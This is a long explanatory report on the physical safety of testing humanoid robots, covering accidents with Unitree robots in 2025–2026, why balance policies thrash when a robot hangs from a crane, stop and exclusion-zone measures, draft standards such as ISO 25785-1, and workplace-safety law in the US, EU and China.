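The complaint quotes Figure's stated value "Move Fast & Be Technically Fearless". There are reasonable arguments for working this way. A prototype changes so often that a detailed procedure may be out of date within a week, and people who have to follow outdated instructions learn to ignore all instructions. Tests also reveal faults, including dangerous ones, so a team that tests more often may build a safer robot. Some DARPA teams banned safety lines early on for a similar reason.

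The daily routine takes less time than these arguments suggest. If four people spend ten minutes on checks at the start of an eight-hour day, they lose about 2% of their working time. They can lose far more time to a fall that damages a hip.

Reviewing software takes more time. A team that loads 20 new policies a day would spend over three hours on ten-minute reviews, but it could save most of that time by sorting the changes. A new policy that runs within unchanged speed and torque limits, with nobody in reach, needs only a version number and a spotter. A change to the limits, the stop or the radio link needs a full review, because everyone on the floor depends on them.

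The same principle can resolve much of the conflict between working quickly and following safety procedures. Most of the rules exist because people are close to the robot, so a team that wants fewer rules can move the people away. If the robot is behind a fence with an interlocked gate, engineers can repeatedly test forceful movements, such as punching a refrigerator.

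## From May 2025: Recorded accidents with humanoids under test

Most of what the public knows about accidents with humanoids comes from short videos. The table lists seven events in which a robot under test or on display hurt someone, nearly did, or broke something. None reportedly caused a death or a lasting injury.

| Date | Robot and activity | People nearby | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
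| Early May 2025 (video spread) | Unitree H1 hanging from a crane | Two handlers | No injury, equipment knocked over |
| July 2025 (video spread) | Unitree H1 hanging from a crane | Technicians | No injury, crane fell |
| 25 December 2025 (video posted) | Unitree G1 copying a man in a motion-capture suit | The man and someone filming | Kick to the man's groin |
| 18 February 2026 (video shared) | Unitree G1 performing | Apparent operator, crowd | Bleeding nose |
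| August 2026 | Robots practising sprints in Beijing | Onlookers | No reported injury, damaged robot |
| 7 September 2026 | Humanoid starting a program in Shaoxing | An engineer | No injury, remote control kicked away |
| 22 October 2026 | Unitree H2-X attempting a side flip | Conference visitors | No reported injury, robot lost part of a leg |

### The H1 on the crane

The May 2025 video shows an H1 hanging next to two men, apparently at a test site in China. In *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, Ngo (2025) reports that the robot suddenly flailed its arms and legs, knocked over equipment and forced the men to back away. According to heise's *Humanoid robot lashes out during tests*, the movements made the frame slip. One of the men pushed it back into place and switched the robot off, and both escaped unhurt.

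The handlers were lucky not to be injured, because the H1 is strong. New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* gives its joint torque as 360 newton-metres. If the knee can produce that much, the shin could press on someone with a force of 900 newtons at 40 cm from the joint.

Nobody appears to have officially confirmed the cause. Ngo cites preliminary reports of a coding error, and heise also considers such an error likely. New Atlas reports a YouTube channel's theory that the robot, hanging by its head, sensed a fall and tried to correct it. The same channel placed the event at a public show, not in a factory, so the location is also uncertain. Unitree had not answered New Atlas's questions when the article appeared.

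OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, has since repeated the guess, listing a faulty rebalancing algorithm as the cause. The entry also classes the event as harming people, although the news reports agree that nobody was hurt.

Whatever the cause, one man had to walk up to a thrashing robot to switch it off. Someone standing out of reach, ready to press the emergency stop, could have done it sooner. According to MYBOTSHOP's *Unitree H1* page, the emergency stop is L2 and B on the remote control, which puts the robot in damping at any time. The operator has no reason to hesitate when an H1 is on a crane, because it stays hanging instead of sinking to the ground as a standing one would.

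A cap on joint speed would have helped even before anyone could react. If an arm is 0.7 m long and only the shoulder turns, a cap of 1.5 radians per second keeps the hand to about 1 m/s, which is just within the limit calculated earlier for a 3 kg arm hitting someone's chest. A hanging robot doesn't need quick steps to keep its balance, so engineers can cap all its joints this low until its feet are on the floor.

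### A policy started in the air

In July 2025 another H1 thrashed on a crane until the whole apparatus fell, narrowly missing technicians. It belonged to REK, a company that develops headset control for fighting robots. This time a handler, REK's Cix Liv, gave a cause: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground" (Ngo, 2025, *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears*).

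This is the only one of the seven events for which a named person who was there has explained the failure. But Liv also asked people to make the video go viral so he could pay for repairs. Some viewers suspected a publicity stunt, and nobody has independently verified the clip. The explanation is still plausible, because B-Human forbids lifting its football robots in walk mode for the same reason.

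In the video, Liv asks his colleagues what they ran. Apparently he didn't know which program they were about to start, though he was close enough to the robot that he needed to know.

### Why a balance policy can thrash when the robot hangs

A whole-body policy repeats a loop, typically about 50 times a second:

1. The policy receives the angle and speed of each joint, and the tilt and rotation of the trunk.
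2. It calculates a target angle for each joint.
3. The motors drive the joints towards those targets.
4. The feet push on the floor, and the floor pushes back. Engineers call this push the ground reaction force. It holds the robot up and turns its body.
5. The next sensor readings show how far the body has moved, and the loop starts again.

Engineers usually train the policy in a physics simulator and then load it onto the robot, as Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* explains. In the simulator, the policy learns how its actions change the next readings. If the simulated robot always had a floor under it, every action the policy learned depends on step 4.

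If the robot leans forward by 5 degrees on the floor, the policy swings a leg forward, the foot lands ahead of the centre of mass, and the push from the floor stops the fall. In the air, the foot has nothing to land on. Swinging the leg forward also tips the trunk further forward, because the hip motor turns the leg and trunk in opposite directions. The next readings therefore show a bigger lean, and the policy responds with a bigger, faster step.

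A simple formula shows how the error grows. If each step removes a share *c* of the lean, then

next lean = (1 − *c*) × current lean

On the floor, *c* might be 0.8, so the lean shrinks from 5 degrees to 1 and then to 0.2. In the air, each step adds to the lean, so *c* is negative. If it is −0.4, the lean grows from 5 degrees to 7, 10, 14 and 19 over four steps, which take 1.2 seconds at 0.3 seconds each. These values of *c* are only examples, but any negative value makes the lean grow.

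The growth ends when the motors reach their limits, and by then the limbs are moving about as fast as they can. When a leg reaches the end of its range and stops, the trunk swings back, and the same process may start in the opposite direction. The arms move too because a whole-body policy also uses them for balance.

The policy may also not have been trained on such readings. *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (2024) describes an H1 policy trained in simulation on highly varied terrain, but even rough terrain gives the robot ground to stand on. Simulators also check for falls, which LocoMuJoCo's *Unitree H1* detects from the robot's orientation, the height of its centre of mass and the angle of its back joint. Training programs commonly restart the robot after a fall, so the policy gets little training on what happens next, and its output for unfamiliar readings can be almost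 anything.

Engineers can train policies on a wider range of situations. The policy in *Embrace Collisions* (2025) learned to handle unpredictable contacts and extreme body rotations so that the robot could lie down and get up from the ground as people do. That doesn't show that the policy would keep a robot from moving violently while hanging from a crane.

This would also explain the May video, but so would other mistakes. If the code swaps two joints or reverses the sign of a tilt reading, each correction also makes the error worse, even with both feet on the floor. The robot's recorded commands and sensor readings could show which mistake it was, but nobody appears to have published them.

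### Checking for the ground first

A ground-contact check would probably have prevented the July accident. The robot's controller would not start a balance policy until the feet had carried most of the robot's weight for, say, one second. Robots without force sensors in their feet can estimate this from knee torque. By the earlier calculation, each knee of a standing 47 kg robot supplies about 23 newton-metres, whereas a hanging lower leg needs only a few. A load sensor on the hoist provides a second check, because it reads about 460 newtons when the robot hangs and almost nothing when the tether is slack.

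The check should continue while the policy is running, in case someone lifts the robot. The controller could switch to damping when both feet have been off the floor for too long. A 30 cm jump keeps a robot in the air for about half a second, so a team testing jumps needs a longer limit than one testing walking.

The check belongs in the controller, not in the policy, because labs also run policies that other people trained. For example, *H2 Whole-Body Motion Tracking Policy*, a free download for Unitree's H2, comes with a warning that nobody has validated it on hardware. While a robot is hanging, a lab should test only the stop and individual joints, and should wait until the robot's feet are on the floor to test the balance policy.

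### Kicked by his own movement

In a December 2025 video, a man in a motion-capture suit stands next to a G1 in what looks like an office. He shadow-boxes and kicks the air, and the robot copies him about a second later. Futurism's *Man Operating Robot Accidentally Makes It Kick Him Directly in the Nutsack* reports that the robot slipped in front of him and kicked him in the groin. He went down in pain, but the reports don't mention a diagnosis.

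The person who posted the video blamed the delay, which they expected to fall to perhaps 0.1 seconds as the technology improves. According to Notebookcheck, the footage also shows the G1 missing a turn and then carrying on with the next kick. If so, a shorter delay would not have been enough. However quickly a robot copies each step, if it misses a 90-degree turn and then walks 1 m, it ends up 1.4 m from where it should be.

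Unitree's response addressed responsibility more than the cause. The company said that it had supplied only the hardware and that the buyer had developed the combat program (Lam, 2025, *Elon Musk laughs as rival Chinese humanoid robot kicks its teleoperator*).

More distance would have prevented the kick. The suit measures how its wearer moves, but a robot that only copies those movements doesn't adjust for where the wearer is standing. With a one-second delay, a G1 walking at 1 m/s covers another metre after the wearer stops, and its leg can reach roughly 0.7 m further. A 2 m gap would cover that, but if the robot misses a turn, it may keep walking towards the wearer for as long as the wearer keeps walking, so a rail between them is safer than any fixed gap.

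A stop button would probably have been too slow to prevent the kick, but someone else should have had one ready for when the man collapsed and the robot copied that too. A person in a suit still controls the robot while doubled up in pain, and can hardly be expected to find a button.

A robot can also kick someone without malfunctioning. At a show in Urumqi on 1 June 2026, a G1 performing a martial-arts routine kicked a boy in the stomach as it spun. He had come too close, according to Gadget Review's *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China*. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was working "as intended". Although this was a public show and not a test, a lab rehearsing such a routine needs to keep people just as far away.

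### Hurt while catching a fall

In February 2026, a G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd in China, and a man who appeared to be its operator tried to grab it. The robot hit the ground, thrashed its limbs and struck him in the face. *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* (Landymore) describes him squatting afterwards with a bleeding nose.

Eren Chen, who shared the video, wrote that the robot was trained to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall. Chen also mentioned heavy bleeding and a possible fracture, but didn't cite a doctor. He says he works for Booster Robotics, a competitor of Unitree, so he has a reason to blame the design. Landymore adds that G1s in other videos often thrash after falling.

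Chen's explanation is plausible. If training rewards a robot only for getting up quickly, nothing discourages it from kicking whatever is in the way. But a balance policy that keeps running after a fall could produce similar movements, since it would be correcting for a 90-degree tilt. The video doesn't show which program was in control.

A firm rule against catching a falling robot would have kept the man's face away from its feet. He should have stepped back and pressed the stop, so that the robot went limp instead of trying to get up. People break this rule by instinct and because robots are expensive, so managers need to say in advance that they would rather repair a robot than have someone hurt catching it. The software can also wait for the operator's permission before the robot gets up.

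### Robots that could not brake

Teams preparing for the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026 had trouble stopping their sprinting robots. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which a robot ran past the finish line at top speed, hit a padded wall, stumbled backwards and fell, with sparks shooting from its hip. In another video, Unitree's new "Superman" robot hit an electrical box.

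Futurism, which published the article, could not confirm that the first video was real, but footage from several angles suggests it was. The Daily Wire calls the robot a Unitree H1, while Landymore doesn't name the model. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* also mentions robots thrashing, and lists property damage but no injuries.

The immediate cause is visible, since the robots didn't slow down in time. Why they didn't is less clear. Braking from a sprint takes a lot of room. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) gives the robot's top speed as 12.66 m/s. To slow down without falling, a robot has to put its feet ahead of its centre of mass. If they land 30 cm ahead on average and the centre of mass is 0.9 m high, the robot slows by about 3.3 m/s every second:

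braking distance = 12.66² / (2 × 3.3) ≈ 24 m

If a person has to trigger the braking, half a second of reaction time adds 6 m to the stopping distance. Cutting the power doesn't solve this, because a robot that falls at this speed could slide about 16 m on a floor with moderate friction. At this speed, a robot as heavy as an H1 would also have about nine times the energy it would have when toppling from a standstill.

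The zone should have been wider, with at least 30 m of clear track after the finish and nobody standing behind the padding. The electrical box shouldn't have been there either, because a robot that breaks one open could expose live wires. A team without that much space should cap the speed. By the same calculation, a robot moving at 5 m/s would travel 2.5 m during the reaction time and less than 4 m while braking.

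Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that many events at the games ran fully autonomously, without remote controls. These rules made a separate stop button more important. A robot can have a button that only stops it and still run autonomously.

### A kick at the remote control

The accident in Shaoxing on 7 September 2026 is the clearest example of a stop control in the wrong place. After an engineer started a program, the humanoid made a movement like an attack, turned towards him and kicked, according to La7's *Robot umanoide Unitree fuori controllo, calci volanti sfiorano l'ingegnere*. The kick knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt, according to RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026).

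If this robot, like the G1 and the H1, receives its stop command through the remote control, its first kick removed the only means of stopping it. A spotter standing several metres away with a second stop control could still have stopped the robot. The engineer could also have started the program from outside the robot's reach, where neither kick would have come near him.

RT en Español, a Russian state outlet, reports that the developers blamed either faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor, so they apparently hadn't found the cause. Reports also disagree on who the developers were. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) names researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, while the Greek news site iefimerida (2026) describes a test of a Unitree robot. Both could be right if the researchers had programmed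 a Unitree robot they bought.

The footage is fairly good evidence. La Stampa's *Il robot umanoide scalcia all'improvviso* attributes it to a security camera, which would have been running whether or not anything happened, so a stunt is less likely than in a clip that a company filmed and posted itself.

In October, Unitree's H2-X lost part of a leg in a failed side flip at a conference in Hangzhou, one day after the company unveiled it. Unitree did not answer questions from Global Times (*Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). A part that breaks off at a height of 1 m and flies sideways at 5 m/s lands more than 2 m away, then slides. The exclusion zone for flips and kicks therefore needs a net or a screen as well as a line on the floor.

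### Why nobody can calculate an injury rate

These events show what can go wrong, but not how often. Videos of accidents spread when they are dramatic or funny, and they exist only because somebody happened to be filming. An engineer who gets a finger pinched in a G1's elbow may only tell a colleague. heise notes that reports of such malfunctions don't usually reach the public. The alleged near miss with a refrigerator at Figure became known through a lawsuit, and the injuries of Tesla's data collectors through journalists.

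All seven events involve, or appear to involve, Unitree robots, but this doesn't show that Unitree's robots are more dangerous than others. According to Unitree's prospectus (2026), the company shipped more humanoids than any other in 2025, and universities, research institutes and developers use its robots widely. More people therefore work beside them, often in places where they are free to post videos. A company that tests its own robots in private can keep accidents from becoming public.

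Databases built from news reports have the same gaps and add errors. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* collects more than a dozen articles about the December kick. Most of the automatic assessments classify it as an incident with an injury, but one classifies it as only a hazard because its source article reported no harm. Another gives the cause as a fault in measuring distance, which neither the person who posted the video nor Unitree had mentioned.

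Official records of accidents with industrial robots are much more useful. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces an account of a death on 29 March 2018. A 63-year-old worker had adjusted a sensor in a robot cell and asked the operator to restart the machines. The worker watched two cycles to see whether the repair had worked, then stepped into one robot's space during the third. The arm came down on the worker's head and pushed it onto a fixture. *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, also in The Machine Record, describes a 2019 case in which someone looking for a fault in a laser went inside the machine and closed the interlocked door behind them.

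Both people were troubleshooting, which engineers beside humanoids do for much of the day. The accounts include the reason each person was within the robot's reach, which the humanoid videos rarely show. No labour inspectorate appears to have published a comparable record of an accident with a humanoid. Inspectors may never hear of the milder accidents, because employers would not normally have to report a nosebleed or a kick to the groin to OSHA.

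Calculating an injury rate also requires the number of hours people work beside the robots, and nobody has counted those either. The closest figures are for data collection. A training site in Cixi, in eastern China, has 40 robots and can produce over 30,000 hours of data a year, according to People's Daily Online's *humanoid robot training facility in Cixi, China's Zhejiang* (2026). Hours of data don't measure hours of exposure, because the data collector may sit behind a fence, two people may stand at the table, or the recordings may leave out the resets.

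A year without injuries at such a site would be weak evidence that the work is safe. If people spent 30,000 hours beside the robots and nobody was injured, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 10,000 hours (the upper limit at 95% confidence is three divided by the number of hours). For 100 full-time workers, that would be 20 injuries a year, about eight times the average in American private industry. The site would need about 250,000 hours without an injury to show that the work is no more dangerous than that average.

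On 23 November 2026, NIOSH invited the public to comment on which hazards of humanoids deserve the most attention and which tests or measures would show how safe the robots are in realistic work. Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the deadline as 22 February 2027. Companies could start counting the hours people spend near powered robots before then. The robots can already log when their motors are on, and a laser scanner at the edge of the exclusion zone could log how long anyone is inside it.

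## From 2025: Standards and law for humanoids still in development

No international safety standard yet covers industrial robots that have to balance, though ISO is writing one. For now, a company building a humanoid must decide for itself how the robot should stop and how it may fall. Workplace law already protects employees who test the robots.

### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO 25785-1 will set safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO uses this term for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots can have any number of legs, wheels and arms. The standard will apply only in workplaces where public access is restricted or prohibited.

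Agility Robotics proposed the standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Tech Briefs names Agility engineer Kevin Reese as project leader in a US leadership group that also includes people from Boston Dynamics and a robotics trade association. Manufacturers know best how their robots fail, but they will also have to pay to meet the standard.

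Some of the ISO standard's exclusions matter on a test floor. It excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it may not apply when a data collector steers every step with a joystick, even though the robot can fall on a colleague just as easily. It would presumably still cover a robot that sometimes walks by itself. The standard also excludes exoskeletons, which some data collectors wear.

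The draft covers hazards that arise when people use a robot as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways. A prototype that runs a new policy every day has no settled intended use. Even after the standard is published, a lab could borrow its methods but would struggle to show that its prototype complies.

By June 2026 the project had reached the committee draft, which experts and national standards bodies review before a wider vote. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That suggests publication around mid-2028, though the last revision of ISO 10218 took nearly eight years. A parallel project to adopt the text as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.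 A second part, on integrating these robots into workplaces, will follow separately.

The drafters have said little in public about what the standard will require when a robot stops or falls. According to Novanta, they want to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. The best available guide to their thinking may be a chapter on stability that Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, one of the US leaders, wrote with four colleagues for the IEEE Humanoid Study Group. The chapter shows what one drafter considers important but doesn't describe the contents of the draft.

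### What the IEEE study group concluded

In the group's September 2025 report, Prather, Keller and their colleagues identify stability as the main barrier to using humanoids near people. They argue that engineers must assume any locked pose is unstable.

They found only one safety standard that doesn't exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1. Its stability tests cover only loads that are too heavy or too far from the base, so they don't show whether a robot can recover from a stumble.

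The group also sees a problem with the usual reliability ratings, which assume that a system behaves predictably, as a relay should when given the same signal. But a balance policy may recover from 999 pushes and fall after the next because one foot is on a dusty patch of floor. The group therefore wants safety ratings for humanoids to include the probability of a fall.

It recommends that the standards bodies ASTM and IEEE first develop measures of stability and repeatable tests, such as walking on uneven ground, carrying loads and recovering from pushes. ISO and IEC would then turn the results into minimum safety requirements. This order makes sense because a limit is of little use if two laboratories can't get the same measurement from the same robot. But ISO is drafting its requirements before most of the tests exist.

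The chapter on classification suggests grading all robots by what they can do instead of defining "humanoid", because any definition would be too narrow or too broad to be useful. One of its example scales rates how a robot reacts to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power.

| Level | Reaction | What it means for someone beside the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to everything | The robot may collapse on them |
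| 1 | Uses brakes to absorb energy | It may still topple |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | Its fall zone shrinks, but it doesn't check who is there |
| 3 | Checks its surroundings, then moves to a safe state | They depend on its sensors and software |
| 4 | Always moves so that a failure endangers nobody | It would collapse away from them |

A sublevel of level 3 is for robots that keep enough power in their joints to reach a safe state after the main supply fails. Level 4 is very demanding. With people on both sides of a robot, there may be no pose from which it would fall safely.

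The scale grades a robot by its best reaction, even if it sometimes reacts in a simpler way. That is a problem for anyone who has to stand near the robot, because a level 3 robot whose computer crashes could collapse like one at level 0. A lab should ask about the worst reaction as well as the best.

For the chapter on human interaction, the group surveyed people about what a humanoid needs to be safe. Respondents wanted several kinds of stop, from cutting the power to returning to a safe state, and easy ways to trigger them. The group also questions whether cameras on the front of the head are enough, since people can approach from behind.

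Some risks don't involve contact. A humanoid that takes over part of a job can change the pace of the work before and after it, which may strain the people who do that work. Data collectors may face similar strain if the robot's schedule determines how fast they reset objects. The group leaves open the important question of how often a humanoid may malfunction before people should consider it unsafe.

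### How strict the rules should be

In December 2025, The Information's *Robot Makers Wrestle With How to Safely Pull the Plug on Humanoids* reported that roboticists were divided over how strict the new standards should be. Strictness matters, for example, in choosing whether the standards should set detailed rules or general outcomes.

A detailed rule might require a robot to be kneeling within two seconds of a stop command. Compliance could be checked with a stopwatch, and a manufacturer under commercial pressure would find it hard to argue that a slower robot complied. But a rule written for current robots may suit later ones as badly as the stop rules for fixed arms suit humanoids.

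A rule about outcomes might require only that a stopping robot doesn't injure anyone nearby. The manufacturer could then choose whether the robot kneels, sits or steps away. According to Novanta's description of its aims, the working group favours this approach, partly because AI control systems are changing so fast.

The study group's findings are a reason not to rely on outcomes alone for now. Without an agreed test, each manufacturer would choose its own evidence that the robot stops safely, and would be tempted to pick the test that is easiest to pass. A standard could specify the details of the test, such as how hard to push the robot, on which floors and how many times, and let the manufacturer decide how the robot reacts.

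### Which laws apply to a robot that is not for sale

Workplace-safety law applies as soon as an employee works near a robot, even if the robot never reaches a customer, while product-safety law mostly applies when a company sells the robot or puts it to regular use.

In the United States, section 5(a)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act (the general duty clause) requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To prove a violation, OSHA must generally show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have reduced it.

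A company would struggle to argue that humanoids are too new for anyone to recognise their hazards if the robot's manual warns that it falls when someone presses the stop, or if the company's own tests have measured dangerous impacts. ISO 25785-1 will be voluntary, but once published it could help OSHA show that the industry knows about a hazard and has a way to reduce it.

OSHA has no standard specific to robots, but its general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, has no exemption for prototypes. It requires employers to protect operators and others in the area from hazards such as moving parts that can trap a hand. The rule's examples of guarding include barriers and electronic safety devices, so a fence or a light curtain could qualify, while tape on the floor would be much harder to defend as a guard.

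Federal workplace safety law protects employees, so it generally doesn't cover unpaid students or data collectors who are genuinely self-employed. Staff at state universities are covered only if their state runs its own approved programme for public employees. An unpaid student testing a humanoid may therefore have to rely mainly on the university's own rules.

In California, Title 8, section 3203 of the state's regulations requires every employer to have a written injury and illness prevention programme. The programme must name the people responsible for it, include training and inspections, and let workers report hazards without fear of reprisal. Employers must also look for hazards when they introduce new equipment or processes. A new policy that changes how a robot moves could reasonably count as a new process. If Gruendel's allegation that Figure had no formal safety procedures is accurate,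 the company may have fallen short of this rule too. Section 6311 of the state's labour code also protects employees from dismissal for refusing work that would break safety rules and create a real and apparent hazard.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. In its guide to the older directive, the European Commission interprets the same exclusion narrowly, as covering equipment that a lab stops using when a particular research project ends. The result depends on what the lab does with the robot:

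- A one-off humanoid built for a single research project is probably exempt.
- A commercial humanoid doesn't become exempt because a laboratory buys it.
- A pre-production robot that its maker is still testing generally isn't on the market yet. The Commission's Blue Guide to product rules treats such units as still in manufacture.
- A company that builds a humanoid and puts it to regular work in its own factory counts as the manufacturer, and must meet the regulation even though it sells nothing.

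A permanent data-collection centre is harder to classify. Its robots may still be prototypes, but recording demonstrations with them every day for a year looks more like regular use than a temporary experiment.

An exemption from the regulation doesn't remove the employer's duties. Directive 89/391/EEC requires employers to assess risks and protect workers in every aspect of their work, and its definition of a worker includes trainees. It also protects workers from being penalised for leaving their posts because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. Directive 2009/104/EC covers any machine used at work and requires a control that stops it "completely and safely". If the control makes a humanoid fall on the person beside it, it arguably doesn't stop the robot safely. National laws put both directives into effect, so a lab also has to check its own country's rules.

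China's Work Safety Law requires businesses to train their workers and tell them about hazards, and it lets workers stop work in an emergency that directly threatens their safety. China's humanoid standards are less immediately useful to a test engineer. In early 2026 a committee under the industry ministry published a framework for future standards, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts. GB/T standards are recommendations, while those marked only GB are mandatory. Prather and Keller's group also mentions a planned Chinese standard that would grade humanoids by intelligence, but a high grade wouldn't show that a robot falls safely.

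### Agility's robot that kneels

On 15 September 2026 Agility unveiled Digit 5, a humanoid for factories and warehouses that is 1.81 m tall and weighs 129 kg, as Фокин (2026) reports in *Андроид Agility Robotics присел при опасном сближении с людьми*. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers. This was a commercial problem because a warehouse can't surround each of 150 robots with its own plexiglass walls, Agility's Daniel Diez explained in Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

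Agility Robotics is aiming for what it calls cooperative safety, which it defines in *Built for the Real World* as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. The robot has to keep that distance because it is so heavy. By the impact formula used earlier, walking into someone's chest at 1 m/s would produce about 870 newtons, three times the contact limit.

An onboard NVIDIA computer runs software that uses data from vision sensors to detect people. Depending on what it detects, the robot goes around the person, stops or sits down. It also uses lights and sounds to warn people before it moves. Koetsier (2026) adds in *Agility Launches Digit 5* that an independent safety controller backs up these functions. Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as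 a person comes around a corner.

Kneeling reduces the energy of a fall and shortens the fall zone. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor when standing, a fall releases about 1,140 joules. Lowering the centre of mass to 0.5 m cuts that to about 630 joules. With its knees and feet on the floor, the robot may also stay upright without power, in which case an emergency stop would not make it fall on anyone.

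But kneeling takes time. If the robot needs half a second to detect a person and two seconds to get down, someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers 4 m before it finishes. A person who appears from behind a corner 2 m away could therefore reach the robot while it is still moving. Better onboard software wouldn't let the robot's sensors detect someone through the wall. According to *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026), Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls, on systems that extend detection beyond the robot's own sensors. The partnership also provides a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot.

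### What has been certified

Agility does not appear to have announced a certificate for Digit 5 or its human detection. Pearl (2026) points out in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* that the approval Agility advertises is for an earlier model. In *Beyond the Hype*, Agility Robotics describes a field evaluation of that earlier robot at a customer's site by a laboratory that OSHA recognises. Such evaluations look at mechanical, shock and interaction hazards. OSHA itself did not approve the robot.

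Agility also lists standards it designed Digit to meet, including ISO 10218, but an outside body would still have to confirm that each model meets them. NVIDIA reports that Agility is joining NVIDIA's inspection laboratory for AI safety systems. This may be a useful check, but NVIDIA supplies the computer and software for the detection system, so a review by a body with no stake in the product would be more credible.

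The 65,000 hours that earlier Digits have worked are weak evidence that the new robot is safe. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the true rate could be as high as 46 per million hours, by the same statistical rule used for injuries. Performance level d, the usual requirement for robot safety functions, allows less than one per million hours. The earlier Digits also worked behind barriers, so those hours don't show how well a robot detects people at close range.

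Agility plans to expand in Europe in early 2027, when the new regulation takes effect. The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. It is debatable whether this includes a detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory. Customers could ask for an independent assessment either way.

### Why a certificate would not protect the developers

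A certificate applies to a particular model and its safety functions, and often to a known task and site. On a test floor, the software and the task can both change.

Agility recalls that when it was a small research team, "the safety of our systems was far from a priority". Its third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if it lost communication with the controller. Later versions had a controller on board and could make a controlled (category 1) stop. The engineers who tested the early versions presumably had less protection than later customers, even though those versions were less predictable.

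Human detection designed for warehouses may also work poorly during development. Warehouse workers mostly walk past a robot, while an engineer may crouch behind it, wear a headset or stand partly hidden by a gantry. Someone has to touch the robot to unhook its tether. If it kneels whenever a person approaches, the team will have to switch off the detection for that task, even though that is when the person is closest to the robot.

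A lab can still use part of the certification approach. The emergency stop, safety controller, gate switch and motor torque limits can stay the same while the policy changes. Outside experts can assess those parts once, and again whenever someone alters them. The lab then assumes that any policy could make any movement the torque limits allow, and places people accordingly.

The detector needs testing before anyone relies on it. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, argues that a polished demonstration doesn't show how a robot will handle rare and confusing situations. A lab can recreate some of these situations without endangering anyone if it moves a mannequin towards the robot on a motorised cart. In some tests, the mannequin should be crouched, holding a box or coming out from behind a post.

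As with the emergency stop, the lab would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 1,000. At one approach a minute, this takes 50 hours. A manufacturer with a finished detector can run these trials, but a team that retrains its detector every day would have to restart them each time, so its engineers should keep the fence.
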